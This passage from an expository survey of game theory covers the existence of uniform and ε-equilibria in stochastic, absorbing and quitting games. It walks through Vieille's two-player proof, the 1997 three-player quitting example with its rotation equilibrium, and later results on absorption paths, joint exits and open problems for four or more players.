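The first step is to take a limit of equilibria of the discounted games. For each discount rate λ, the discounted game has a stationary equilibrium (x_λ, y_λ). Along some sequence of discount rates going to 0, the strategies converge to a pair (x, y) and the payoffs to a pair V = (V₁, V₂). Each Vᵢ is at least player i's minmax value vᵢ, because every discounted equilibrium gives player i at least the discounted minmax value, which converges to vᵢ.

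*Step 2: Compare single actions with V.* In the discounted game, Player 1 can't gain by playing an action a once. As λ goes to 0, the stage payoff loses its weight, and this condition becomes

V₁ ≥ (1 − p(a, y)) · V₁ + p(a, y) · u₁(a, y).

If a can end play against y, then u₁(a, y) is at most V₁. If x_λ also uses a for arbitrarily small λ, Player 1 is indifferent and u₁(a, y) equals V₁. The same holds for Player 2 with the roles exchanged.

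*Step 3. The limit leads to absorption.* If p(x, y) > 0, the payoff is continuous at (x, y), and the players receive V if they play x and y until the game ends. By step 2, neither gains by ending the game in another way. A player might still gain by preventing the end, so the players set a distant deadline and punish each other if play passes it. Players who keep to x and y almost never reach the deadline, and a player who does reach it gets about vᵢ, which is no more than Vᵢ.

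*Step 4: The limit does not lead to absorption, and both players are content to stay.* If p(x, y) = 0 and rᵢ(x, y) ≥ Vᵢ for both players, they play x and y forever. Each checks the other's action frequencies and punishes any deviation, which leaves a deviating player i with at most about Vᵢ.

*Step 5: The limit does not lead to absorption, and one player gets too little by staying.* Suppose r₂(x, y) is below V₂. For small λ, every action that y uses is a best reply to x_λ, so Player 2 would still get nearly V₂ in the discounted game by playing y against x_λ. Staying gives her less than that, so absorption must make up the difference. Since she is playing y itself, the absorption must come from rare actions of Player 1. At least one of these actions, a*, ends play with a payoff of at least V₂ for her. By step 2, a* gives Player 1 exactly V₁.

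The players therefore use x and y, except that Player 1 plays a* with a tiny probability μ at each stage. Player 1 tests whether Player 2 plays y, and Player 2 punishes him if he has not ended the game by a distant deadline. If r₁ is too low instead, the players swap roles.

Sorin's game is an example of step 5 because Player 2's average payoff under the limit strategies is only 1/2, which is less than V₂ = 2/3. Player 1's rare action is Top, which yields expected payoffs of (1/2, 1) when Player 2 mixes its two actions equally. This is one end of the segment of equilibrium payoffs.

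Player 2 would like to choose Right more often, because Top and Right together give her 2. Suppose Player 1 chooses Top with probability one in a million at each stage and, from stage 2,500 onward, punishes her if her overall share of Left is outside the range from 0.45 to 0.55. The probability that he ever punishes an honest opponent is below 0.2 percent, and the probability that the game ends before he starts checking is 0.25 percent. By deviating, she can raise her payoff from 1 to at most about 1.1, and a narrower range with an even smaller chance of Top reduces this gain further. But the game lasts a million stages on average, so these strategies are good only over much longer horizons.

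Thuijsman, in *Recursive Games*, applies the method to a game in which the deadline does the work:

| | Player 2 chooses Left | Player 2 chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Top** | 0, 0; they play on | −2, 1 forever |
| **Player 1 chooses Bottom** | −1, 2 forever | −1, 1 forever |

In the discounted equilibrium, Player 1 chooses Bottom and Player 2 chooses Right, each with probability λ/(1 + λ), and V = (−1, 1). In the limit they stay at Top and Left forever, and Player 2 gets 0 instead of 1. Player 1 should therefore choose Bottom with a small probability, which leads to (−1, 2), but he would rather never choose Bottom and get 0. If he is supposed to choose it with probability 0.001, Player 2 can wait 7,000 stages and, if Player 1 has not chosen Bottom by then, choose Right forever, which leaves Player 1 with at most −1. If Player 1 follows the plan, the probability that he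 has not chosen Bottom by then is below 0.1 percent.

This game also has an approximate equilibrium without a deadline. If Player 2 chooses Right with probability 0.00001 at every stage, Player 1 can't safely wait forever, and neither player can gain more than about 0.01 by deviating. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1996) prove in *Recursive Repeated Games with Absorbing States* that every two-player recursive absorbing game has stationary ε-equilibria. The earlier examples without stationary ε-equilibria have more non-absorbing states or more players.

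### Vieille's reduction

With several non-absorbing states, play can move among them before it settles, and the players may have to stay in some groups of states and leave others. Vieille replaces these groups one at a time with something simpler. He first adds constants to the payoffs so that Player 1's are always negative and Player 2's always positive, which does not affect the players' incentives.

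He then looks for sets of states in which the players can circulate, meaning that tiny changes to some stationary strategies let them get from any state in the set to any other without leaving it. Two kinds of set are useful.

A set of states is *solvable* if the players can stay in it and each get a long-run average payoff at least as high as they could expect from deviating and being punished. Vieille replaces such a set with absorbing states that have these averages as payoffs. In the partnership game, the running business is solvable because cooperation gives 3 and a punished defector averages 0. If the averages come from several parts of the set, the players visit the parts in turn and spend a suitable share of their time in each.

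A *controlled* set is one that the players can leave on terms acceptable to both. Leaving may require a rare action from one player, or rare actions from both at the same stage. In the second case, if each plays a rare action with probability 0.001, they leave after about a million stages on average, or later if the joint action does not always work. By then, each has used the rare action about a thousand times, which is enough for the other to test its frequency. Vieille replaces a controlled set with states in which neither player has a choice and play leaves at random with the agreed probabilities. He removes the choices because the players might otherwise use irrelevant actions as a lottery that the original game does not offer.

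The main step of the reduction concerns sets that neither player would want to leave unilaterally. Let x̄ and ȳ be limits of strategies that secure each player's discounted minmax value. Suppose the players can circulate in a set C by making tiny changes to x̄ and ȳ. Suppose also that each player's minmax value is constant on C, and that either player would lower their own by leaving unilaterally. Vieille proves that C is then solvable or jointly controlled.

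To see why, let both players use Mertens and Neyman's strategies at the same time, leaving out any action that would take play out of C unilaterally. Each strategy protects its user, so both players get at least about their minmax values. There are two possibilities:

- If play is certain to leave C, it does so through joint actions, and the places it reaches are on average good enough for both. The set is jointly controlled.
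- If play may stay in C forever, then after some histories it is almost certain to stay. The strategies are by then close to x̄ and ȳ, so the long-run averages under x̄ and ȳ must be good enough for both, and the set is solvable.

After replacing these sets, and some others that one player controls, Vieille sets the payoffs in all remaining non-absorbing states to 0. The result is a recursive game in which Player 2's payoff is positive in every absorbing state and she has a stationary strategy that guarantees absorption whatever Player 1 does. Vieille proves that every equilibrium payoff of this game is also an equilibrium payoff of the original one. The payoffs he set to 0 do not matter because play visits those states only finitely often.

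### Solving the recursive games

Vieille (2000) solves this class in the companion paper, *Two-player stochastic games II*. In the games that come from the reduction, Player 1's absorbing payoffs are negative, so he prefers to play forever and get 0, while Player 2 wants to reach an absorbing state.

Solan (2000), in *Stochastic Games with 2 Non-Absorbing States*, describes Vieille's method. For each ε > 0, Player 2 may use only strategies that give every action positive probability, which guarantees that the game ends and makes the payoffs continuous. Vieille maps each pair of stationary strategies to Player 1's best replies and a set of almost optimal stationary strategies for Player 2. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some pair belongs to the set assigned to it. He then lets ε go to 0 and uses the limiting behavior of these pairs to construct approximate equilibria.

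Solan's own method is closer to Vrieze and Thuijsman's. He restricts Player 2 in a similar way, but finds an equilibrium of the restricted game and follows it as the restriction weakens. This works for games with at most two non-absorbing states, and Solan gives a larger game in which it fails.

Simon (2011), in *A Proof of the Vieille result using a kind of discount factor*, returns to discounting, but lowers Player 2's evaluation of a move only if play comes back to the state where she made it. If play comes back n times, the discount is (1 − δ)^n, however long play spends elsewhere. Ordinary discounting penalizes all delay, including time spent in states irrelevant to the decision. Simon also does not discount moves that are likely enough to leave the state for good.

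Simon had hoped to cover games with countably many states, but did not succeed and suspects there is a counterexample. One obstacle is that small gains from deviating can add up. Simon shows that if a game has n states, the players' behavior is stationary and payoffs differ by at most M, then the players are in an ε-equilibrium if no one-stage deviation gains more than ε³/(nM). With n = 10, M = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.0001, and it approaches zero as the number of states grows.

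Together, Vieille's two papers prove that every two-player stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform equilibrium payoff.

### Where the proof needs two players

With two players, the most that Player 1 can guarantee himself (his maxmin value) equals the least to which Player 2 can hold him (his minmax value). With three, the minmax value may be larger, because two punishers who randomize independently can't always coordinate well enough. Mertens and Neyman's strategy guarantees a player only his maxmin value, but an equilibrium has to give him at least his minmax value. Vieille's argument, in which all players protect themselves at once, therefore no longer guarantees them enough for an equilibrium.

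Step 5 of the proof for absorbing games is hard to extend to three players for a different reason. With two players, if Player 2 gets too little by staying, only Player 1 can be responsible for ending the game, and he is indifferent about doing so. With a third player, two others may share that responsibility. An action that ends the game acceptably for one of them may give the other too little, and a mixture that suits everyone may require each of them to act at the right rate, even though one would rather wait for the other.

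Vieille remarks that it is unknown whether the reduction extends to more players. Simon thinks the alternative proof is highly unlikely to extend to three players, but does not rule it out.

### Games in which one player moves at a time

These difficulties disappear in games of perfect information. Thuijsman and Raghavan proved in 1997 that such games, with any number of players, have exact equilibria under the long-run average payoff.

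The proof can use a 1969 theorem of Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman that both sides in a zero-sum game of perfect information have optimal stationary strategies without randomization. The theorem applies to the zero-sum game between each player i and all the others acting together. The others don't need to coordinate random choices, so they can hold player i to exactly the amount vᵢ(z) that she can secure alone.

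Each player i uses her own optimal strategy from these games, so she gets at least vᵢ(z) from every state z that play reaches. Nobody is supposed to randomize, so the others see any deviation at once and punish the deviator. If player i moves in state z, none of her actions can raise the expected value of vᵢ above vᵢ(z), since otherwise she could have secured more than vᵢ(z). She therefore can't gain by deviating.

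Thuijsman gives a two-player example with no stationary ε-equilibrium for small ε. In state A, Player 1 can stop, which gives payoffs (2, 1) forever, or gamble. The gamble leads with equal probability to (3, −1) forever or to state B. In state B, Player 2 can wait, with a payoff of 0 for both players, or send play back to A.

If Player 2 sends play back with any positive probability, Player 1 prefers to gamble until he gets 3. Player 2 then prefers to wait in B. But if she always waits, the gamble is worth only 1.5 to Player 1, so he stops in A, and she then prefers to send play back.

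Threats break this cycle. Player 1 plans to stop in A, and Player 2 plans to wait in B. If she ever sends play back to A, he gambles, which gives her −0.5 on average. These strategies form an equilibrium, but both players get 0 if play starts in B. They do better if she sends play back the first time and he stops, with the threat that she will wait in B forever if he gambles. The payoffs are then (2, 1) from either state. The general construction proves that an equilibrium exists, but the one it produces may not be the best.

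### Payoffs that depend only on the distant future

Vieille's theorem concerns long-run averages, but players may evaluate an infinite play in other ways. For example, a player may want a system to return to a safe state infinitely often, or may judge a stream of payoffs by the highest one that keeps recurring. Like long-run averages, these payoff functions are prefix-independent, or *shift-invariant*.

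Flesch and Solan (2022), in *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs*, prove that every finite two-player game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0 if the payoffs are bounded, shift-invariant and Borel-measurable (a technical condition that makes expected payoffs well defined). Their result is weaker than Vieille's in one respect, because it covers only the infinite game, while his also covers all long finite games.

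Flesch and Solan's proof follows Vieille's reduction and uses his solution of the recursive games unchanged. The reduction needs new tools, because these payoffs have no discounted version whose equilibria or optimal strategies could have a limit. They replace Mertens and Neyman's theorem with Donald Martin's 1998 theorem, which shows that zero-sum games with very general payoffs have a value. This value still depends only on the current state, since the past does not affect the payoff, but the strategies that secure it may be very different from stationary ones.

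This makes cheating harder to detect. In Vieille's proof, the players use nearly stationary strategies, so each can compare the other's action frequencies with the agreed ones. If the agreed probabilities keep changing with the history, there may be no stable frequency to check. Flesch and Solan instead use a general property of probability measures. Given a set of plays that occurs almost surely when the players are honest, one can choose a slightly smaller set that still has probability close to 1. If play leaves this smaller set, the players know it after finitely many stages and punish at that point.

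## What is known for three or more players?

With three players, an equilibrium may require taking turns. In a two-player absorbing game, the players can always stay close to one stationary profile and enforce it with tests and threats. In the quitting game that Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze published in 1997, three players can reach an equilibrium by taking turns, but not with stationary strategies. Solan proved in 1999 that every three-player absorbing game has a uniform equilibrium payoff, using this kind of turn-taking and the methods for two players. Four players may need more complicated schedules. In July 2026, Neyman still called the existence of a uniform equilibrium payoff in every finite game a foundational open problem.

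### Taking turns

The 1997 example is a quitting game with these payoffs:

| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Player 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Only Player 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Only Player 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 3 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three, or nobody ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a player quits alone, she gets 1, the next player in the cyclic order 1, 2, 3, 1 gets 3, and the remaining player gets 0. So each player would like the player before her to quit.

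Suppose Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 at stage 1, Player 2 does so at stage 2 and Player 3 at stage 3, and the rotation then repeats. With probability 1/8 nobody quits in the first three stages, so the expected payoffs g satisfy

g = ½(1, 3, 0) + ¼(0, 1, 3) + ⅛(3, 0, 1) + ⅛g,

which gives g = (1, 2, 1). If Player 1 does not quit at stage 1, it is Player 2's turn, and the expected payoffs from then on are (1, 1, 2). At stage 1, the players therefore face the following choices:

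| | If she quits at stage 1 | If she continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 1 | 1 |
| **Player 2** | ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½ | ½ · 3 + ½ · 1 = 2 |
| **Player 3** | ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1 | ½ · 0 + ½ · 2 = 1 |

No player gains by deviating at stage 1 or, by symmetry, at any later stage. Waiting forever does not help either, because the other two players still take their turns and the game is certain to end. The rotation is therefore an exact equilibrium.

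Solan explains this geometrically, following a suggestion by Vieille. The payoffs from a lone quit add up to 4, while those from a joint quit add up to at most 2. If only one player at a time risks quitting, the expected payoffs lie in the triangle with corners (1, 3, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (3, 0, 1). A player who randomizes must be indifferent, so she expects 1 both before and after her turn. In the rotation, the expected payoffs move from (1, 2, 1) to (1, 1, 2) to (2, 1, 1) and back to (1, 2, 1), along the edges of a smaller triangle. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze proved that the points on these edges are the game's equilibrium payoffs.

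To see why no stationary profile works, suppose the players quit with probabilities a, b and c at every stage, and that these are so small that two players almost never quit together. If Player 1 waits, he gets 3 if Player 3 quits first and 0 if Player 2 does, so he expects 3c/(b + c). If he quits, he gets about 1. He is willing to randomize between waiting and quitting only if these payoffs are equal, which requires b = 2c. The same condition is c = 2a for Player 2 and a = 2b for Player 3. Together these give b = 8b, which is impossible for a positive b.

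There is also no equilibrium in which one player never quits. If Player 1 never quits, Player 2 gains nothing by waiting, so she has to quit before Player 3 does. Player 1 then gets 0 and would do better by quitting himself.

Larger quitting probabilities do not help. When joint quits are taken into account, Player 1 is willing to quit only if b ≥ 1.5c, and the others' conditions are c ≥ 1.5a and a ≥ 1.5b, which cannot all hold. Nor can the players make the gains from deviating as small as they like. If all three quit with the same tiny probability, each gets about 4/3, but a player who instead never quits gets 3/2.

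The players can spread each turn over several stages. If a turn lasts ten stages, the player whose turn it is quits with probability about 0.067 at each stage, so the probability that she quits during the turn is still 1/2. This is still an exact equilibrium, but in some similar games the players need to spread their turns. *Absorption paths and equilibria in quitting games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues, 2022) discusses a variant by Solan in which Player 3 gets 1 + η instead of 1 if she quits together with Player 1. In the original rotation, she could then gain η/2 by quitting at stage 1. For small η > 0 the variant has no exact equilibrium, but longer turns make joint quits so unlikely that the rotation is an ε-equilibrium.

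### Three-player absorbing games

Solan's 1999 proof, like Vrieze and Thuijsman's, starts from a limit of stationary equilibria of discounted games, but Solan first modifies those games by capping each player's expected stage payoff at her minmax value. Without the cap, a player may accept a bad ending because she collects high payoffs before it. In the undiscounted game, those earlier payoffs have no effect on her overall payoff once the game ends.

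Let x be the limit of the equilibrium strategies in the capped games, and g the limit of the payoffs. If x itself never ends the game, then

g = α · (capped stage payoffs at x) + (1 − α) · u,

where u is the average payoff when the game does end and α is the share of the discounted weight that falls before the end, both in the limit. The capped payoffs are at most the minmax values, and g is at least as high as the minmax values. So if α is below 1, u must be at least g for every player. The rare actions that end the game are, on average, good enough for everyone.

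If x ends the game, the players can play x. If α = 1, they can stay at x forever. Threats deter deviations in both cases, much as they do with two players.

Rotations are used when the game ends only through rare actions. Suppose first that the game has the structure of the 1997 example, where each player has two actions and the game ends as soon as anyone quits. A player who sometimes quits in the discounted equilibria is indifferent between quitting and continuing, so in the limit quitting alone gives her exactly her part of g. The average u gives her at least as much, so u lies in the part of the payoff triangle where each player gets at least what she would get by quitting alone. Solan shows that when such a region exists, the players can rotate around its edges as in the 1997 game, and that there is a stationary equilibrium when it does not.

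In general, players may have more actions, and some endings may require two players to act at once. Solan uses a combinatorial lemma to show that, if no rotation works, the players can mix several ways of ending the game at fixed rates. Any ending that a player brings about alone then gives her exactly her expected payoff, and no other action gives her more.

The method works even without the lemma for absorbing games with any number of players, provided the players form two teams and teammates have the same payoffs. Extending it to several non-absorbing states is harder. In *The Modified Stochastic Games*, Solan caps what a player can earn over all visits to a group of states. The resulting discounted games have stationary equilibria, but he derives uniform equilibria from them only for a certain class of games.

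Even quitting games become more difficult with a fourth player. Solan and Solan note in *Quitting Games and Linear Complementarity Problems* (2018) that every three-player quitting game has a stationary ε-equilibrium or one in which at most one player risks quitting at each stage. Solan and Vieille gave a four-player example in *Quitting games* (2002) that has neither when ε is small. Its simplest equilibrium repeats every two stages, and two or more players must sometimes risk quitting at the same stage.

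In all the classes solved before the four-player example, the players could stay close to one stationary profile and deviate from it only with small probability. In the 1997 game, they can do this by making their turns very long. Solan notes that no equilibrium payoff in the four-player example can be obtained this way, so looking for a limit of stationary strategies, a common method of proof, may not be enough.

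### Working backward without a last stage

In 2001, Solan and Vieille solved a large class of quitting games with any number of players. If nobody ever quits, everyone gets 0. Their theorem requires that

- a player who quits alone gets 1, and
- a player who quits together with others gets at most 1.

The 1997 game meets both conditions. Every quitting game that meets them has, for every ε > 0, a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium in which the players repeat the same cycle of quitting probabilities forever. A smaller ε may require a longer cycle.

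The proof resembles backward induction, but there is no last stage from which to start. Let w be the payoffs the players expect if nobody quits today, and let G(w) be the resulting one-shot game. Solan and Vieille look for a sequence of payoffs w₁, w₂, w₃, … such that each wₖ is an approximate equilibrium payoff of G(wₖ₊₁). The corresponding quitting probabilities form a strategy profile for the endless game.

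The proof uses only payoffs w in which at least one player gets 1 or less. By Nash's theorem, G(w) has an equilibrium. If everyone continues in that equilibrium, some player must get exactly 1 and is therefore indifferent about quitting. She can raise her probability of quitting by ε without lowering anyone's payoff by much. If someone quits with positive probability, a similar adjustment ensures that the game ends with probability at least ε. In both cases, at least one player still gets 1 or less, so the step can be repeated.

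Repeating it extends the sequence backward, since each new payoff belongs to an earlier stage. To get an infinite sequence that runs forward, Solan and Vieille start from the set W of all allowed payoffs. Let W₁ be the set of payoffs that the players can get today if tomorrow's payoffs lie in W, let W₂ be the set they can get if tomorrow's lie in W₁, and so on. These sets are nonempty and compact, and each contains the next, so some payoff belongs to all of them. A limiting argument then gives an infinite sequence starting from that payoff.

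At each stage, the game ends with probability at least ε, so its expected duration is at most 1/ε stages. A player may be able to gain up to Mε by deviating at one stage, where M is the largest payoff in absolute value. Over the whole game, these gains could add up to M. Solan and Vieille show that if they add up to too much, some player can give everyone at least 1 by quitting alone, and the game then has a stationary ε-equilibrium.

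### Topology and linear complementarity

Later proofs relax the conditions on payoffs. Call a player *normal* if quitting alone gives her at least her minmax payoff. Simon (2012) shows in *A topological approach to quitting games* that every quitting game whose players are all normal has approximate equilibria, provided that the answer to an unanswered question about topological dynamics is yes.

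Solan and Solan use only the payoffs from lone quits. They first subtract a constant from each player's payoffs so that she gets 0 if she quits alone. Column i of their matrix R then contains every player's payoff if Player i quits alone. (They leave out some players who can wait for others to quit, because they benefit whenever one of the remaining players quits alone.)

For a given vector q of continuation payoffs, the *linear complementarity problem* is to find vectors w and z with no negative entries such that

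w = q + Rz, and for each i, wᵢ = 0 or zᵢ = 0.

Here zᵢ is the weight on Player i's quitting alone and w gives the resulting payoffs, up to a change of scale. The second condition means that a player may quit only if her payoff is 0, which is what she gets by quitting. A matrix is a *Q-matrix* if the problem has a solution for every q. Solan and Solan prove that if R is not a Q-matrix, the quitting game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. If R is a Q-matrix, their method produces approximate equilibria in which players use shared random signals.

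The matrix for the 1997 game is

| | Player 1 quits | Player 2 quits | Player 3 quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 gets** | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| **Player 2 gets** | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| **Player 3 gets** | −1 | 2 | 0 |

A matrix with this pattern of signs is a Q-matrix if and only if its determinant is positive. The determinant here is 8 − 1 = 7, so this is a Q-matrix and the theorem does not establish an equilibrium without signals. The rotation is such an equilibrium, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. If each −1 were a −3, the determinant would be 8 − 27 = −19, and the theorem would apply.

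### Measuring time by the chance that the game has ended

If the players in the 1997 game make each turn longer and longer, their probability of quitting at each stage goes to 0. In the limit, nobody quits, and everyone gets 0 instead of the equilibrium payoff. The fixed-point proof fails for undiscounted games because of the same loss of absorption.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues avoid it by replacing the stage number with the total probability t that the game has ended. However many stages each turn takes, Player 1 quits while t rises from 0 to 1/2, Player 2 while it rises to 3/4, Player 3 while it rises to 7/8, and so on. The schedule is the same in the limit, where each player quits at a random moment during her turn. An *absorption path* gives, for each t, the probability that the game has ended with each possible set of players quitting. It can combine discrete stages, at which several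 players may quit together, with periods of continuous time, in which only one player can quit at any moment.

Absorption paths can also describe limits that no ordinary strategy profile can reproduce. Suppose each of n ≥ 2 players quits with probability 1/k at every stage. As k grows, each player's probability of ending the game alone approaches 1/n, and the probability of a joint quit goes to 0. In an ordinary strategy profile, if every player has a positive chance of quitting at each stage, joint quits also have positive probability. An absorption path avoids them by letting all players quit at the same rate in continuous time.

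The set of absorption paths is compact and payoffs are continuous on it, so taking limits no longer loses any probability of absorption. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that, apart from games with certain simple equilibria, a quitting game has ε-equilibria for every ε > 0 if and only if it has an absorption path on which no player can gain by deviating at any point. They find such paths for a new class of quitting games. One such path is enough to show that a game has ε-equilibria for every ε > 0, but the theorem does not prove that every quitting game has one.

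*The APS approach for undiscounted quitting games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues, 2026) adapts a recursive method by Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti to compute equilibrium payoffs. The method starts with a set of possible continuation payoffs, keeps the payoffs that players can achieve today with continuations from that set, and repeats. The paper considers only absorption paths on which one player at a time randomizes between quitting and continuing.

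Without discounting, the original method keeps too much, as Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues explained in *Algorithms for Computing Equilibrium Payoffs in Quitting Games* (2022). Set the payoff from quitting alone to 0 again. If w is today's payoff, v is the continuation payoff and Player i quits with probability p, the condition is

w = p · (payoffs if i quits alone) + (1 − p) · v, with wᵢ = 0.

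If p = 0, then w = v, so a payoff can serve as its own continuation payoff even if no player ever quits. In a four-player example, the method leaves many payoffs even though no equilibrium of the required type exists.

The 2022 version therefore also records which players can follow which. Suppose Player j takes over from Player i. At that moment, both players expect a payoff of exactly 0. Just before, Player j's expected payoff is a mixture of 0 and her payoff if Player i quits. She must not prefer to quit earlier, so Player i's quitting must benefit her. Just after, Player i must not expect a negative payoff, so Player j's quitting must hurt him. In the 1997 game, these conditions allow only the order 1, 2, 3, 1.

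The algorithm uses a graph with an arrow from each player to every possible successor. It divides the players into groups in which each player can reach every other by following arrows, and solves the groups in an order consistent with the arrows between them. It computes the payoffs exactly if the turn cannot pass around a loop of successors without anyone quitting. In a five-player example that violates this condition, it retains the payoff (0, 0, 0, 20/71, 20/71), which no equilibrium of this type can produce. Even an exact computation does not prove that all quitting games have equilibria, since some need two players to randomize at once.

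### Ending the game together

In December 2025, Solan and Vieille extended the backward construction from quitting games to *positive recursive* absorbing games, in which every player's payoff is zero until the game ends and positive once it does. Their theorem covers any number of players and any finite number of actions.

The theorem depends on which combinations of actions let play continue. Suppose that Players 1 and 2 each choose whether to wait or push, and the game ends only if they push at the same stage:

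| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 waits** | play continues | play continues |
| **Player 1 pushes** | play continues | the game ends |

Two non-absorbing action profiles are neighbors if they differ in only one player's action. A *connected component* consists of all the profiles reachable from a given profile by moving between neighbors. In the example, the three profiles that let play continue form one component.

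A component is *rectangular* if it contains every combination of the actions that appear in it. The component in the example is not rectangular, because each player's push action appears in it but the profile in which both push does not. If pushing alone ended the game, the only non-absorbing profile would be the one in which both wait, and a single profile is a rectangular component.

The two players in the example can end the game by pushing together, but neither can end it alone. Solan and Vieille call this a *joint exit*. More generally, a joint exit from a profile is a set of at least two players, with an action for each, such that the game may end if all of them switch to those actions but cannot end if only some do. A component is not rectangular if and only if there is a joint exit from at least one of its profiles, possibly a randomized one.

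If some joint exit gives every player at least as much as she could get by ending the game alone, it leads directly to an equilibrium in which the players involved take the required actions with small probability and all players test one another's behavior. The proof therefore focuses on games in which every joint exit gives some player less than she could get by ending the game alone.

The players divide time into blocks. Let w be the payoffs they expect if the game survives a block. Solan and Vieille define a map f so that f(w) gives the payoffs at the start of the block in an approximate equilibrium. How they define it depends on whether the players want to wait for w:

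- At every non-absorbing profile, some player may prefer to end the game. The block then lasts one stage, and the players use an equilibrium of the one-shot game with continuation payoffs w. That equilibrium must end the game with positive probability, since otherwise somebody would gain by ending it.
- At some non-absorbing profile, nobody may prefer to end the game, but at least one player may be indifferent. Over the block, an indifferent player then ends the game with a small total probability, at most ε.
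- If neither of these applies, there is a non-absorbing profile at which everyone strictly prefers to wait. The players then use a joint exit, stopping when its total probability has lowered somebody's expected payoff to what she could get by ending the game alone.

To illustrate the joint exit, add a third player to the example and let each player quit alone for a payoff of 0.4. Suppose that a joint push by Players 1 and 2 gives (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), and start from w = (1, 1, 1). Everyone prefers to wait. If the joint push has a total probability of 0.75 during the block, then

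f(w) = 0.75 · (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) + 0.25 · (1, 1, 1) = (0.4, 0.85, 0.625).

Player 1 is now indifferent between waiting for this block and quitting, so he can quit with a small probability in the block before it. If the payoffs when he quits are (0.4, 0.2, 0.8) and he quits with total probability 0.01, the payoffs at the start of that earlier block are about (0.4, 0.844, 0.627).

As in Vieille's proof for two players, Players 1 and 2 push so rarely that the block must be very long, which gives the others time to test how often each of the two pushes.

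Rectangular components have no joint exits, so the construction can fail there. If every player prefers waiting for the payoffs w to ending the game alone, nobody will end it, and the players may never receive w.

Solan and Vieille scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, start with (1, 1, …, 1) at the end of the last block, and apply f repeatedly to find the payoffs at the start of each earlier block. The chance that the game ends might shrink so fast from one application to the next that the game could continue through all the blocks. In that case, the payoffs would converge, and the construction could continue from their limit with only a small error.

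A theorem of Solan and Solan turns this idea into a finite sequence of payoffs w⁰, w¹, …, wᴷ, with wᴷ = (1, 1, …, 1). For any small δ > 0, they can choose the sequence so that

- the differences between each wᵏ and f(wᵏ⁺¹) add up to at most δ, and
- the probabilities of ending in the individual blocks add up to at least 1/δ.

The game then continues past all the blocks with probability at most e^(−1/δ), or about 0.7 percent for δ = 0.2, so it hardly matters that the players cannot all get 1 afterward. A player also has no reason to prolong the game to reach the end, because she can get at most 1 there and the construction already makes waiting for 1 unprofitable.

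In the resulting strategy, the players follow the block strategies in order and punish anyone who uses a forbidden action or fails a statistical test. Small gains could accumulate across blocks, so Solan and Vieille make the permitted errors small enough that their sum stays below ε. They prove that no player can gain more than 7ε by deviating. Since ε is arbitrary, every positive recursive absorbing game without rectangular components has an undiscounted equilibrium payoff. This payoff is also a uniform equilibrium payoff because the two concepts coincide in these games.

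### Rectangular components

The December 2025 theorem does not cover quitting games. A quitting game has only one non-absorbing profile, in which every player continues, so the game's only component is rectangular.

Rectangular components are easier to handle if at least two players have several actions that let play continue. In *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (2018), Eilon Solan, Omri Solan and Ron Solan use such actions as a lottery, which lets the players produce a public random signal within the game. In the simplest version, two players each toss a fair coin and everyone sees whether the results match. Neither player can change the odds alone, because one fair coin is enough to make a match and a mismatch equally likely.

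Their theorem covers *general quitting games*, in which each player has one action that ends the game and one or more continue actions, which do not. If at least two players have two or more continue actions, the game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. As Solan and Vieille describe the result for positive recursive games, the game must have exactly one component, which must be rectangular, and every action profile must end the game with probability 0 or 1.

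Together, the two theorems suggest that the difficult components are the rectangular ones in which at most one player has a choice. But even without such components, Solan and Vieille do not know how to prove existence for all positive recursive absorbing games. One game may contain both rectangular components that allow lotteries and components with joint exits, and the two proofs use different methods.

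Payoffs that are not positive cause another problem. In a positive recursive game, a player who can end the game alone always gets at least her minmax value by ending it in the best way. Without positive payoffs, she may get less. The construction may then lower her payoff to her minmax value before it reaches what she would get by ending the game, so she would not want to end it. Solan and Vieille do not know how to define f if she is the only player whose payoff has reached such a limit.

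### Repeated games with long-run payoffs

In some endless games, having many players is not an obstacle. *Existence of Equilibria in Repeated Games with Long-Run Payoffs* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan, 2022) studies repeated games with *tail-measurable* payoffs. Apart from a technical condition, this means that changing the players' actions at finitely many stages never changes the payoffs. For example, a player might win if everyone chooses the same action infinitely often.

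"Existence of Equilibria in Repeated Games with Long-Run Payoffs" proves that every repeated game whose payoffs depend only on long-run play has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, if each player has finitely many actions. The number of players may be finite or countably infinite, and payoffs may depend on the long run in much more complicated ways than through averages.

This theorem does not solve quitting games. One can write a quitting game as a repeated game by letting the players continue to choose actions after someone has quit and ignoring those choices. But the payoffs then depend on who quits first, so changing one player's action at a single stage can change every player's payoff. In a repeated game with tail-measurable payoffs, no single action affects the payoffs, and the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to is the same after every history.

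### What remains unproved

Existence theorems for any number of players also cover some games with special transitions. Solan mentions games in which both payoffs and transition probabilities are sums of contributions from each player. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues cite results by Flesch and colleagues for games in which each player controls one component of the state.

| | Three players | Four or more players |
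|---|---|---|
| Quitting games | Proved for all | Proved under various conditions |
| Absorbing games | Proved for all | Proved for special classes |
| Games with several non-absorbing states | Proved for special classes | Proved for special classes |

Four-player quitting games are the smallest of these classes without a general theorem. In 2022, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues said that nobody knew whether all of them have ε-equilibria, and neither their later work nor the December 2025 theorem settles the question. The question is the same for uniform ε-equilibria, because Solan and Vieille proved in 2001 that every undiscounted ε-equilibrium of a quitting game is also uniform.

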